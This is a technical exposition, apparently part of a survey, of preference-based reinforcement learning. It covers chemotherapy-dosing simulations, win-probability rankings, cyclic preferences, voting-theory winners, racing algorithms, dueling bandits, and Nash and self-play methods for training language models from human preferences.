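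Fürnkranz and colleagues also tried comparing only two randomly chosen actions in each state. This took more simulation per comparison, because rolling out two actions gives only one comparison, while rolling out five gives up to ten. But for the same number of comparisons, the success rates were similar. So asking about two actions at a time loses little if a person makes the comparisons and simulation takes little compute.

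### Choosing chemotherapy doses

The second study used preferences that do not reduce to a single reward. It took a simulation of cancer treatment from Zhao and colleagues, in which a patient receives a dose of chemotherapy each month for six months. The patient's state consists of the tumour's size, Y, and the drug's toxicity, X. With a dose D between 0 and 1, and starting values X₀ and Y₀, the monthly changes are

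change in Y = 0.15 · max(X, X₀) − 1.2 · (D − 0.5)

change in X = 0.1 · max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 · (D − 0.5).

Once the tumour reaches size zero, it does not return. The monthly death rate is e^(X + Y − 4), so a patient whose tumour size and toxicity both stay at 1 has about a 13% chance of dying within a month.

While there is a tumour, the dose terms cancel in the sum X + Y, so a higher dose shrinks the tumour and increases toxicity without directly changing the risk of death. Once the tumour has gone, a lower dose only reduces toxicity. Unlike a constant dose, a policy that responds to the patient's state can therefore use high doses until the tumour disappears and low doses afterwards.

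Zhao and colleagues had trained a policy with numeric rewards. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, this required four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a death, and Zhao and colleagues noted that these numbers strongly influenced the results. The −60 is a problem because it fixes how much extra risk of death the learner will accept for any other benefit. If a reduction in tumour size earned 6 points, the learner would accept up to 10 percentage points of extra risk to achieve it. With a penalty of −600, it would accept only one. An infinite penalty does not solve the problem. Wirth and colleagues note that it breaks ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms. Every treatment in this simulation also carries some risk of death, so all treatments would tie at minus infinity.

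Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the scores with a rule for comparing two runs:

- If the patient survives only one of them, that run is better.
- If the patient dies in both, they are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one run is at least as good as the other if its highest toxicity during treatment and its final tumour size are both no greater. If each run is better on one criterion, they are incomparable.

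The algorithm trained on 1,000 simulated patients, with starting tumour sizes and toxicities drawn at random between 0 and 2. The possible doses were 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. For each pair of doses in a given state, the algorithm compared ten pairs of runs. It then applied a sign test, which checks whether chance could easily explain the difference in wins, and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often at the 10% level.

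The researchers then tested the learned policy on 200 new patients against the four constant doses and a policy that chose doses at random. On average, higher constant doses left smaller tumours but caused more toxicity, so none of the four was better than another on both criteria. Randomising among the constant doses could beat the random policy on both criteria, but not the learned policy. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate, and the differences were significant at the 5% level.

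These results show that the algorithm can learn a useful treatment policy from incomplete comparisons, but not whether it beats a learner trained with the −60 reward, because the study did not include one. The comparison rule also treats a death in the first month and a death in the sixth as incomparable, even though most patients would care about the difference. A policy therefore gets no credit for extending a patient's life by five months if the patient still dies during treatment.

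Removing the −60 does not remove the exchange rate either. Suppose one patient in ten dies after one dose and nobody dies after another, but the riskier dose gives slightly less toxicity and a slightly smaller tumour whenever the patient survives. The riskier dose then wins about nine pairs in ten, which is enough to pass the sign test, so the algorithm would prefer it however small the improvement. The rule puts survival first when comparing two runs, but counting wins over many runs does not preserve that priority.

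### Why the 2013 survey calls the method value-based

In the cancer study, the algorithm did not compute utilities for trajectories or values for policies. Wirth and Fürnkranz still classed it as value-based because they described it as learning a relative version of a *Q-function*. A Q-function gives the expected total reward from taking an action in a state and then following the policy. The relative version takes two actions and returns 1 if the first has the higher expected total reward and 0 otherwise.

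This description fits the pendulum study, where the roll-outs estimated expected rewards. It fits the cancer study less well, because those comparisons were not based on Q-values. The algorithm counted which dose won more often, and there may be no way to assign values to the doses that matches those counts. The two studies used the same algorithm with different tests in step 3, so whether the algorithm is value-based depends on the test.

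Wirth and colleagues reclassified the algorithm in 2017 but still listed it among value-based methods when discussing how algorithms optimise a policy. This is partly justified because the votes give each action a score. But the scores only rank actions within the same state, so they do not show which of two policies is better overall when each chooses better in a different state. The algorithm also does not apply the 2012 paper's dominance rule. It improves a policy action by action without defining what makes one policy better than another, so it does not fit any class in the 2013 division.

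### Learning from more than the first action

The 2012 algorithm needs many comparisons. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that it uses at least 300 per round with its published settings and three actions. Each comparison provides information only about the first action in a run, and the algorithm discards its old data after every round.

Wirth describes a successor that also learns from later actions. If two runs pass through the same state and take different actions there, the result may reveal something about those actions too. Outside the shared states, both runs follow the current best policy, which the method assumes is good enough not to have caused the difference. Suppose there are K shared states, and in each one the first run is equally likely to have taken the better or the worse action. Suppose also that its chance of winning equals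 the fraction of shared states in which it took the better action. If the first run wins, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it took the better action in any particular shared state as

(K + 1) / 2K.

This is 1 for one shared state, 0.75 for two and 0.55 for ten. The more states two runs share, the less their comparison reveals about each action.

A second version assumes that every step contributes about equally to the total reward, as in tasks where the aim is to finish quickly. Wirth tested both versions on balancing a pole, the mountain car and a two-link swinging arm. The second version learned all three tasks with one comparison per round. The first needed one per round for the mountain car, 15 for the pole and 45 for the arm. On the pole and the car, the new method converged with few enough comparisons that the 2012 algorithm could have completed only one round. Unequal contributions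 made the learned policy worse. In a small grid world where steps cost 10 on average, it was about 4% worse than the best policy when the standard deviation of the costs was 1, and 16% worse when it was 3.33.

Wirth also gave the learner the exact ratio between the two runs' total rewards, which helped only slightly more than giving it the winner alone. A standard algorithm that received a numeric reward at every step did much better on the pole task and somewhat better on the other two. In these tasks, knowing which steps were good was more useful than knowing how much better one run was. But all three tasks score a run by its number of steps, so they do not test choices like the one between the firm and light grips, where the size of the difference decides which policy is better.

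The comparisons in these experiments came from hidden rewards. Wirth used annotated chess games to learn from human judgements. Fürnkranz and colleagues had wanted to do this too, but their algorithm needs comparisons of runs it has just generated, and annotations cover games people have already played. Wirth instead turned each preference between two moves into a preference between the positions they led to, and fitted a numerical evaluation of positions to these preferences. A chess program can use such an evaluation by searching ahead, assuming that the opponent will choose the replies that are worst for the program.

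The database contained 86,767 annotated games, which yielded about 190,000 move preferences and 5.05 million position preferences. Wirth compared positions only within the same game, because one annotator's "decisive advantage" may be another's "moderate advantage". In a first experiment using only move preferences, the program generally played better the more preferences it learned from. It was clearly stronger than a version with random weights (Elo 2332) but much weaker than the original hand-tuned program (Elo 2966). One likely reason is that the annotated positions were not typical of those the program has to evaluate. Adding positions in which one side had an overwhelming advantage improved its play.

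## Relational ranking by win probability

Dominance leaves the firm grip and the light grip unranked. A simpler rule is to run both policies many times, compare the handovers, and prefer the policy that wins more often. The *win probability* of π over π′ is the chance that the expert prefers a trajectory drawn from π to one drawn independently from π′:

W(π, π′) = the sum of P(τ | π) · P(τ′ | π′) over all pairs with τ ≻ τ′.

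Under this rule, π is better than π′ if W(π, π′) is greater than W(π′, π), and the two are equally good if these numbers are the same.

The light grip, π′, wins when it produces a smooth handover and the firm grip, π, produces an awkward one, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The firm grip wins whenever the light grip drops the bottle, which has probability 0.2. The two tie when both handovers are smooth, which has the remaining probability of 0.4. The light grip ranks higher because it wins more often.

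### The case for counting wins

The rule can compare any two policies, even when some trajectories are incomparable, because an incomparable pair counts as a win for neither policy. The win probability is also easy to estimate. The learner runs both policies, the expert compares the resulting trajectories, and the share of wins approaches the true probability as the number of runs grows.

Ranking policies by win probability never reverses a ranking by dominance. If π dominates π′, Russell's pairing matches each run of π′ with a run of π that is at least as good. Against an independent run of π′, π therefore does at least as well as another run of π′ would. That other run would win and lose equally often, so π wins at least as often as it loses. If the expert's ranking is total and has no ties, π wins strictly more often than it loses unless the two policies have the same trajectory distribution.

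Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a more ambitious argument. They study language models, where a trajectory is a response to a prompt, and ask which ways of scoring a model respect the comparison data. They impose two conditions:

- If the model and its opponent each have only one possible response, the score must increase with the probability that people prefer the model's response.
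- If a model behaves like one model 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its score must be the same 70–30 average of their scores. The same must hold for mixtures of opponents and of prompts.

Any model is a mixture of models that always give one response, so a score that meets the second condition must be an average over pairs of responses. The first condition determines what is averaged, so the score is either the win rate against the chosen opponent or a variant that averages some increasing function of the preference probability. Zhang and Ranganath prove that no other score meets both conditions.

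The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the averaging condition. Expected utility averages in the same way, and someone who wanted to judge a policy by its worst outcome would reject the condition. The theorem also concerns scores against a fixed opponent, whereas the rule above compares each policy directly with each rival. Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that train directly for win rate did worse than the theory suggested, because the optimisation was difficult.

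### Where the exchange rate comes from

The firm grip is better only if the gap between awkward and drop is more than 1.5 times the gap between smooth and awkward. The win rule favours the light grip without using the expert's judgement of these gaps, so it must rely on some other basis for comparing them.

With the firm grip as the fixed opponent, each handover can be scored by its chance of beating one of the firm grip's handovers, counting a tie as half a win. The firm grip is smooth half the time and awkward half the time, so a smooth handover scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, an awkward one 0.25 and a drop 0. The light grip's average score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the firm grip's average against itself is 0.5. Against a fixed opponent, the win rule therefore ranks grips by expected utility, with these scores as the utilities. The gap between awkward and dropped is only 0.5 times the gap between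 smooth and awkward, and the firm grip would rank first only if that ratio exceeded 1.5.

These gaps depend on how often the firm grip produces each kind of handover, not on how bad a drop is. If the bottle held acid and a drop injured the person, the light grip would still win by 0.4 to 0.2. Dominance is too sensitive to rare disasters, while the win rule is not sensitive enough to disasters. Under the win rule, a policy that is smooth 51% of the time and drops the bottle 49% of the time beats one that is always awkward.

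### Three policies in a cycle

Each rival policy defines a different implicit utility, so the results of pairwise comparisons may not form a consistent ranking. Suppose an expert ranks nine possible handovers from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Policy P draws from handovers 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, policy Q from 1, 6 and 8, and policy R from 3, 5 and 7. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hazła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) gives these numbers as a well-known set of three-sided dice. Comparing any two policies gives nine equally likely pairs of handovers.

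| Contest | Pairs that the first policy wins | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 2–1, 4–1, 9–1, 9–6, 9–8 | 5/9 |
| Q against R | 6–3, 6–5, 8–3, 8–5, 8–7 | 5/9 |
| R against P | 3–2, 5–2, 5–4, 7–2, 7–4 | 5/9 |

P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. The expert's judgements are consistent, since they put all nine handovers in a single order. The cycle comes entirely from how the rule extends that order to policies.

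All three policies have an average rank of 5, so none dominates another, because a dominating policy with a different distribution would have a higher average rank. The averages are equal because the win margins are equal. A handover's rank is one more than the number of handovers below it. Comparisons within a policy add a fixed total to its ranks, so its average rank depends only on its total wins against the other two policies, and here each policy wins one contest by as much as it loses the other. In *Balanced Non-Transitive Dice*, Schaefer and Schweig (2016) use this relationship to prove that when the numbers from 1 to 3n are divided equally among three dice, the three win probabilities around the circle are equal exactly when the dice have equal totals. They also construct such cycles for dice with any number of sides from three up.

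A cycle can be stronger than 5/9, but only up to a point. If n policies form a cycle and each beats the next with the same probability, that probability is at most

1 − 1 / (4 cos²(π / (n + 2))),

where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. The limit is about 0.618 for three policies and 2/3 for four, and it approaches 3/4 as the cycle gets longer. Earlier mathematicians had found the limit, and Rooney (2025), in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice*, proved that dice can achieve every fraction between 1/2 and that limit. So a cycle cannot consist entirely of lopsided wins if the trajectories themselves are in order.

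How often cycles occur depends on how closely matched the policies are. Hazła and colleagues describe a result for random many-sided dice whose faces are drawn from a uniform distribution. Three such dice with equal averages form a cycle about a quarter of the time. If the averages are free to differ, the die with the higher average almost always wins and cycles become very rare. They also proved that cycles become very rare for a wide class of non-uniform face distributions, even with equal averages. The result for uniform faces suggests that cycles matter most among policies of similar quality, which a search tends to produce as it closes in on good ones, although learned policies are not random dice.

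### Choosing a winner despite cycles

Elections have the same problem. If three voters rank the candidates a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, a majority prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Voting theorists have developed several ways to pick winners despite such cycles, and preference-based reinforcement learning uses three of their ideas.

A *Condorcet winner* is a policy that no other policy in the set beats. Among the three grips from earlier, the light grip is a Condorcet winner, since it beats the firm grip and dominates the late one. P, Q and R have no Condorcet winner, because each loses to one of the others.

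The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty set of policies whose members all beat every policy outside it. It always exists, because the set of all policies qualifies if nothing smaller does. In the grip example it contains only the light grip, and in the cycle it contains P, Q and R. Adding a fourth policy that always produced the worst handover would not change the Smith set, because P, Q and R would all beat it.

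The *Copeland score* of a policy is the number of rivals it beats. Since it is a number, it ranks all the policies without cycles, though it may leave ties. Every member of the Smith set scores higher than every policy outside it. If m of the K policies are in the Smith set, each member beats all K − m outsiders. An outsider loses to all m members and can beat at most the K − m − 1 other outsiders.

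The score again gives each policy a number, but that number depends on which other policies are in the set. P, Q and R each have a Copeland score of 1. If an exact copy of Q is added, P beats both copies, so its score rises to 2 and it becomes the only Copeland winner. Copying R instead makes Q the winner, and copying P makes R the winner. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) raises this problem as an objection to Copeland winners. It also points out that a Copeland winner can lose to a policy that isn't a Copeland winner, as P still loses to R after Q is copied. Copies are a practical concern for any learner that generates policies by slightly changing old ones.

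Ties cause another problem. A policy that draws uniformly from all nine handovers wins 4/9 of the time against each of P, Q and R, loses 4/9 and ties 1/9. No policy beats it, so it is a Condorcet winner, but its Copeland score is 0 because it doesn't beat any policy either. P, Q and R each score 1. A Condorcet winner is sure to have the highest Copeland score only if it beats every rival. A randomised policy that no other policy beats exists under quite general conditions.

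An alternative is the *Borda winner*, the policy with the highest average win probability against its rivals. Unlike the Copeland score, this average takes margins into account, so a policy that narrowly beats every rival may rank below one that beats most of them easily. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports that in tests with rankers (programs that order search results), the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped only 51% of the time.

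Condorcet winners become rarer as the number of options grows. Hazła and colleagues report that when very many voters rank the candidates at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner is about 91% with three candidates, 51% with ten and 26% with 27. If every pairwise contest is almost tied, the chance falls to 75% with three candidates and about 2% with ten. Random voters are a poor model of a robot's policies, but a learner that compares dozens of similar policies should not count on finding one that beats each of the others.

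### Searching for policies with a race

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) built a learning algorithm on these ideas in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning: Evolutionary Direct Policy Search using a Preference-based Racing Algorithm*. They adapted a method that Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009) had used to learn from numeric rewards in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*.

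Both methods describe a policy by a list of numbers, its parameters θ. In the cancer-treatment simulation, for example, the policy sets the dose at 1/(1 + e^(−θ·s)), where s is the patient's tumour size and toxicity. An *evolution strategy* then searches for good parameters:

1. Draw several candidate parameter lists from a normal distribution.
2. Run the resulting policies and select the best few.
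3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the selected candidates, and stretch it in directions that have led to improvement.
4. Return to step 1 with the new distribution.

The search uses the order of the candidates but not their scores. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel valued this because noise disturbs a ranking less than it disturbs estimates of absolute performance. Busa-Fekete and colleagues saw that it also let them replace the rewards in step 2 with preferences without changing the rest of the search.

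Step 2 is a *race*, which uses few runs on candidates that are clearly good or bad and more on those that are hard to tell apart. In each round, the preference-based race draws a new trajectory from every policy that still has an undecided comparison with another policy. It then estimates the win probability between two policies by comparing every trajectory from one with every trajectory from the other. If two trajectories are incomparable, each policy gets half a win.

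The race also places a confidence interval around each estimate. With K candidates, n runs of each, a cap of n_max runs and a permitted error probability δ, the interval extends on each side by

√( ln(2K² · n_max / δ) / 2n ).

There are n² comparisons, but the formula contains n because they all reuse the same n runs of each policy. Once the interval for a contest lies entirely above or below 1/2, the race treats that contest as settled. It selects a policy when enough rivals can no longer match its number of wins, and discards one when enough rivals are certain to finish ahead of it. The race ends when every relevant contest is settled or when it reaches the cap.

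### What the race guarantees

Let κ be the number of policies the race has to select. If no contest is exactly even and the cap is high enough, the race returns the κ policies with the highest Copeland scores with probability at least 1 − δ. These policies therefore include the whole Smith set if it has at most κ members, and otherwise all belong to it.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues also bound the number of runs. For each policy, let Δ be the distance between 1/2 and the win probability in its closest contest. Their bound on the runs of that policy is

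ln(2K² · n_max / δ) / (4Δ²).

Halving the margin of the closest contest therefore quadruples the number of runs. However, the factor of 4 in the published bound's denominator is inconsistent with the paper's confidence intervals. Even if the estimated win probability is exactly right, the interval excludes 1/2 only after more than twice as many runs as the bound gives. The estimate may also be off by as much as the interval allows, so a safe bound is 2 · ln(2K² · n_max / δ) / Δ², eight times the published one.

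For P, Q and R, Δ is 5/9 − 1/2 = 1/18. With an error probability of 5% and a cap of 10,000, the published bound gives about 1,200 runs per policy. The intervals require about 2,400 runs per policy if the estimates are exact, and the safe bound is about 9,800. Comparing 2,400 runs of one policy with 2,400 of another involves 5.8 million pairs. A computer can apply a fixed rule to that many pairs, but a person could manage only by sorting the runs, which takes far fewer comparisons if the judgements are transitive.

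The guarantee covers a single race. Busa-Fekete and colleagues leave open whether a series of races, each with different candidates, converges to a good policy. Because Copeland scores depend only on the current pool, a policy can win its race and still lose to one from an earlier generation.

### Races between artificial policies

Busa-Fekete and colleagues first compared their race with the reward-based one on artificial data. Each race had to pick the best five of ten options, with at most 300 samples per option, and the researchers repeated every setting 1,000 times. In one set of tests, the samples followed normal distributions with different means. In the other, each sample was 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus a fixed amount that differed between options.

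In its basic form, the preference-based race needed significantly fewer samples than the reward-based race and was at least as accurate in most settings. They attribute this to the statistical efficiency of counting wins. Another likely reason is that the reward-based race's confidence intervals depend on the range of possible rewards and widen with it. They assumed a range of 8 for normally distributed rewards, which have no limits, whereas a win probability always lies between 0 and 1. Refinements that tightened both races' confidence intervals helped the reward-based race more.

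In the tests with bonuses, if two options differ only in their bonus, and the difference is less than 1, the option with the larger bonus wins unless it draws 0 and the other draws 1. It therefore wins 75% of the time, whether its advantage is 0.5 or 0.001, so making the bonuses larger hardly changed the number of samples that the preference-based race used. This is helpful if any improvement is worth having, but counting wins does not distinguish a trivial improvement from a large one.

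The option with the higher mean also had the higher win probability in each of these contests. The experiment therefore compares how quickly the two races reach the same answer, and does not test which answer is better when they disagree.

### Cancer treatment again

The second test used the cancer simulation and comparison rule from the preference-based policy iteration study. Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained their method on up to 10,000 simulated patients and compared it with the original evolutionary search with numeric rewards, preference-based policy iteration, and SARSA(λ), a standard reward-based algorithm. They tested each learned policy on 300 new patients and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. No other method outperformed theirs on toxicity, tumour size and death rate all at once.

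An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, gives exact death rates for a similar experiment that was limited to 5,000 training patients and added noise to the learner's observations.

| Method | Learns from | Deaths within 6 months | Deaths within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search with preference race | preferences | 20.9% | 71.1% |
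| Preference-based policy iteration | preferences | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| Evolutionary search with reward race | rewards | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| Constant dose of 0.4 | nothing | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| SARSA(λ) | rewards | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Random doses | nothing | 35.5% | 78.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the two evolutionary searches, which use the same kind of policy and differ only in the race. Six-month deaths were 28.3% with the numeric race and 20.9% with the preference-based race, even though the researchers had tuned the settings for expected numeric utility. Over twelve months the difference almost disappeared, possibly because the comparison rule treats two deaths as incomparable. When 71% of patients die, about half of all pairs consist of two deaths and favour neither policy.

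In the 2014 experiments, the rewards and the preferences led to different policies. SARSA(λ) learned fastest and earned about as much total reward as the evolutionary methods, but the preference-based methods had better survival when training was limited to fewer than 4,000 patients. When the researchers changed the simulation so that more patients survived, the preference-based methods earned no more reward than constant or random doses but had the best survival. Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that the rewards did not express the real objective. A more cautious reading is that each method did well on what it learned from, since only the comparison rule gives survival absolute priority.

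The experiments provide little evidence about the race's formal guarantee. In the 2014 study, each race had seven candidates, an error probability of 20% and a cap that began at three runs and never exceeded 100. With 100 runs, the interval formula gives a margin of about ±0.23, so the race could separate two policies only if one won at least 73% of the pairs. With fewer than about 20 runs, it could not separate any. The researchers used a slightly less strict version of the formula, but the difference is small here. The search evidently worked well with selections that the guarantee did not cover.

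### Policies as options in a dueling bandit

Choosing among a fixed set of policies in this way is a *dueling bandit* problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one option and receives a numeric reward. In the dueling version, it picks two options and finds out only which one won. Here the options are policies, and a duel consists of running two policies once each and asking the expert which trajectory is better.

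Early work on the problem assumed there were no cycles. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that the version introduced by Yue and colleagues requires the options to form a total order and the win probabilities to meet further conditions. Later algorithms look for Condorcet or Copeland winners instead. Researchers are still studying how many duels are needed to find a Condorcet winner, for example in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026).

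Most of these algorithms also assume that every duel has a winner. The firm and light grips tie in 40% of their duels, and a learner that forced the expert to choose would get arbitrary answers in those cases. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) introduces an algorithm that accepts ties. Its authors knew of no earlier algorithm for identifying winners in that setting, so they tested theirs against existing ones on duels without ties.

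## Randomised policies that no other policy beats

Each of P, Q and R loses to one of the other two, but none of them beats the policy that draws uniformly from all nine handovers. A learner can produce this policy by picking P, Q or R with equal probability at the start of each run. Game theory gives conditions under which such a mixture exists and methods for finding it.

### The policy game

In the *policy game*, two players each choose a policy without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the difference in win probabilities, W(π, π′) − W(π′, π), and the second player's payoff is the negative of this, so the game is *zero-sum*. It is also *symmetric*, because both players have the same options and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. The first player's payoffs for the three policies are as follows.

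| First player's policy | Against P | Against Q | Against R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1/9 | −1/9 |
| Q | −1/9 | 0 | 1/9 |
| R | 1/9 | −1/9 | 0 |

This game has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, with small payoffs. A *von Neumann winner* is a randomised choice among policies whose expected payoff is at least zero against every single policy. The even mixture qualifies because each column of the table averages zero. It is the only mixture that does, since one with less R than Q loses to P, one with less P than R loses to Q, and one with less Q than P loses to R. If both players use a von Neumann winner, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a *Nash equilibrium*.

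If one policy beats every other, it is the only von Neumann winner, and the learner does not need to randomise. The policy game therefore selects the light grip, and how bad a drop is still does not affect the choice.

### Why an unbeaten mixture exists

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite zero-sum game has a *value*, v. The first player has a mixture that earns at least v on average whatever the second player does, and the second player has a mixture that keeps the first player's average payoff to at most v. In a symmetric game, each player could copy the other's mixture and get the same guarantee. If v were not zero, both players could therefore guarantee themselves a positive average payoff, which is impossible when the payoffs sum to zero. The first player's mixture therefore earns at least zero on average against every policy, which makes it a von Neumann winner. *AI Alignment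 From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this mixture is unique unless certain exact ties occur.

A robot's policies usually have continuous parameters, so there are infinitely many policies. In their 2014 paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that an unbeaten mixture still exists under three conditions: the parameters come from a closed and bounded set, small changes in the parameters change the actions only slightly, and small changes in an action change the probabilities of the next state only slightly. These conditions make the payoff continuous in the parameters, so Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

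Without continuity, an unbeaten mixture may not exist. Suppose the robot can move at any speed up to a limit, the expert always prefers a faster handover, and the robot drops the bottle only at the limit itself. For any mixture of speeds, some speed just below the limit beats it more than half the time. If noise in the motors made the chance of a drop rise smoothly with speed, the theorem would apply again.

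A mixture draws one policy at random and follows it for the whole run, rather than randomising at every step. If the robot mixes "approach and release on the left" with "approach and release on the right", it always releases on the side it approached, whereas if it tosses a coin before each step, it releases on the other side half the time. A single policy can reproduce the mixture, but its choice of action may have to depend on what the robot did earlier.

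### From voting lotteries to language models

Voting theorists found this solution first. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, among others. In an election, the solution is a lottery over candidates. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies the von Neumann winner with Fishburn's *maximal lottery*.

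Fishburn also developed a utility theory for preferences that may be cyclic. It assigns a number φ(τ, τ′) to each pair of outcomes, rather than to each outcome, to represent the strength of the preference for τ over τ′. Swapping the two outcomes reverses the sign of φ. One policy is better than another if φ(τ, τ′) is positive on average when τ is a trajectory from the first policy and τ′ is an independent trajectory from the second.

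If φ is 1 whenever the first trajectory is better, this is the win rule. If φ is a difference in utilities, u(τ) − u(τ′), it is expected utility. The existence argument works for both, since the game is symmetric and zero-sum either way. For the firm grip against the light grip, the average is

0.1 · φ(smooth, drop) + 0.1 · φ(awkward, drop) − 0.4 · φ(smooth, awkward).

With every strength equal to 1, this is −0.2, so the light grip is better. If the preference for any other handover over a drop has strength 3, it is +0.2, and the firm grip is better. So a relational approach can account for how bad a drop is, but only if someone supplies the strengths, which simple comparisons do not reveal.

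Dudík and colleagues introduced the name "von Neumann winner" in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. They studied settings where the best action depends on a context, such as the user's query in web search, and treated each policy as one option in the game. A language model fits this description, with the prompt as the context and the response as the action.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2023) first studied the equilibrium objective for learning from human feedback. Munos, Valko and colleagues then applied it to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They train a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They look for a policy that no other policy beats under that model. Unlike a model that scores each response separately, a preference model can represent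 cyclic preferences.

### Learning by self-play

One way to find an equilibrium is to train two policies against each other, but this can be unstable and takes twice the memory. Swamy and colleagues show that one policy is enough, because two copies that start out the same and learn by the same rule in a symmetric game remain the same. Their method, *self-play preference optimisation*, repeats these steps:

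1. Run the current policy to produce several trajectories.
2. Score each trajectory by how often it wins against the others.
3. Use these scores as rewards in a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and make a small update.

The rewards change with the policy, because a trajectory's score depends on what the policy currently produces.

The guarantee comes from the learning algorithm having no *regret*, which means that over many rounds its average payoff becomes at least as good as that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. In self-play, the policy's payoff against itself is always zero, so no fixed policy can have averaged much more than zero against the past policies. A fixed policy's average payoff against those policies is the same as its payoff against an even mixture of them, so that mixture is close to a von Neumann winner.

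The guarantee covers the mixture of past policies, not the latest one. The latest policy may cycle without settling. If it mostly plays P, R wins more often and becomes more common. Q then gains the advantage, followed by P again. Storing every past policy would solve the problem but is impractical for a large language model.

### One update of Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm called *Nash-MD* whose latest policy settles. They add a penalty for departing from a reference policy μ, usually the model before this training began. The learning rate η sets the size of each update, and τ sets the strength of the pull towards μ. One update has three steps:

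1. Blend the current policy π with the reference. The blend gives each response y a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's probability of beating a response drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply each response's probability in the blend by e^(η × its win probability), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the current policy plays P 60% of the time, the reference is the even mixture, η is 10 and τ is 0.05. Both exponents in the first step are then 1/2.

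| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Blend | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Win probability against the blend | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.511 |
| New policy | 46% | 24% | 30% |

The blend moves the policy towards the reference, and the reweighting then shifts weight to R, which beats the overused P. Without the blend, the same update gives 59%, 16% and 25%, and repeating it makes the policy spiral away from the even mixture.

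Munos and colleagues measure the distance to the equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If η shrinks on a suitable schedule, the distance after T updates is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

Weakening the penalty by halving τ therefore roughly quadruples the number of updates needed for the same bound. The policy also converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, so if the reference policy strongly favoured P, the resulting policy would too.

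Later work removes some of this bias. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study an "optimistic" update, which predicts the next round's scores from the trend in recent ones. They prove that the latest policy approaches the original equilibrium exponentially fast after an initial period, provided that some equilibrium uses every option. P, Q and R meet this condition, but a language model can produce many bad responses that no equilibrium would use. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible source of instability in simple self-play and stabilises training by solving a series of games with penalties instead.

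### The first experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play with simulated preferences. In one test, three groups each had a consistent ranking of three options, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. Self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly for various group sizes. A learner that fitted a reward model usually settled on a single option.

In another test, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane. Each trajectory lost to those that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, the trajectory that ended further from the centre won. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads its end points evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's end point swept in full circles. The policies matched the equilibrium on average, and the theorem guarantees only that. However, the practical version of the algorithm returns the single past policy that scores best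 on validation data, so the guarantee doesn't cover its output.

When the preferences came from an ordinary reward, self-play learned at least as efficiently as the reward model. It did noticeably worse on some tasks when the comparisons contained random errors, perhaps because it had no reward model to average them out. It did better when the robot had to earn as much reward as possible early in a run but keep its reward below a limit in the last quarter, a goal that step-by-step rewards describe poorly.

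Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise text and used a larger model, PaLM 2, to judge the summaries. The opponent during training was the initial model, the current policy, or a blend of the two. The table also includes a model trained with a conventional reward model for comparison.

| Opponent during training | Wins against initial model | Wins against reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
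| Initial model | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Blend, with 12.5% weight on the initial model | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Current policy | 98.3% | 48.9% |

The policy trained specifically to beat the initial model was worse at beating it than the other two. This may be because wins provide little information about how to improve once nearly every response wins. Munos and colleagues caution that they did not tune the methods carefully, and that the comparison with the reward-trained model also depends on how good the two learned models of human judgement were. They meant the experiment to show only that the approach was workable.

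### Optimising against a fixed opponent

*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, maximises the win probability against a fixed policy μ, minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give the solution. The best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

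π_ref(y) · e^(p(y ≻ μ)/τ),

where π_ref is the reference policy and p(y ≻ μ) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from μ.

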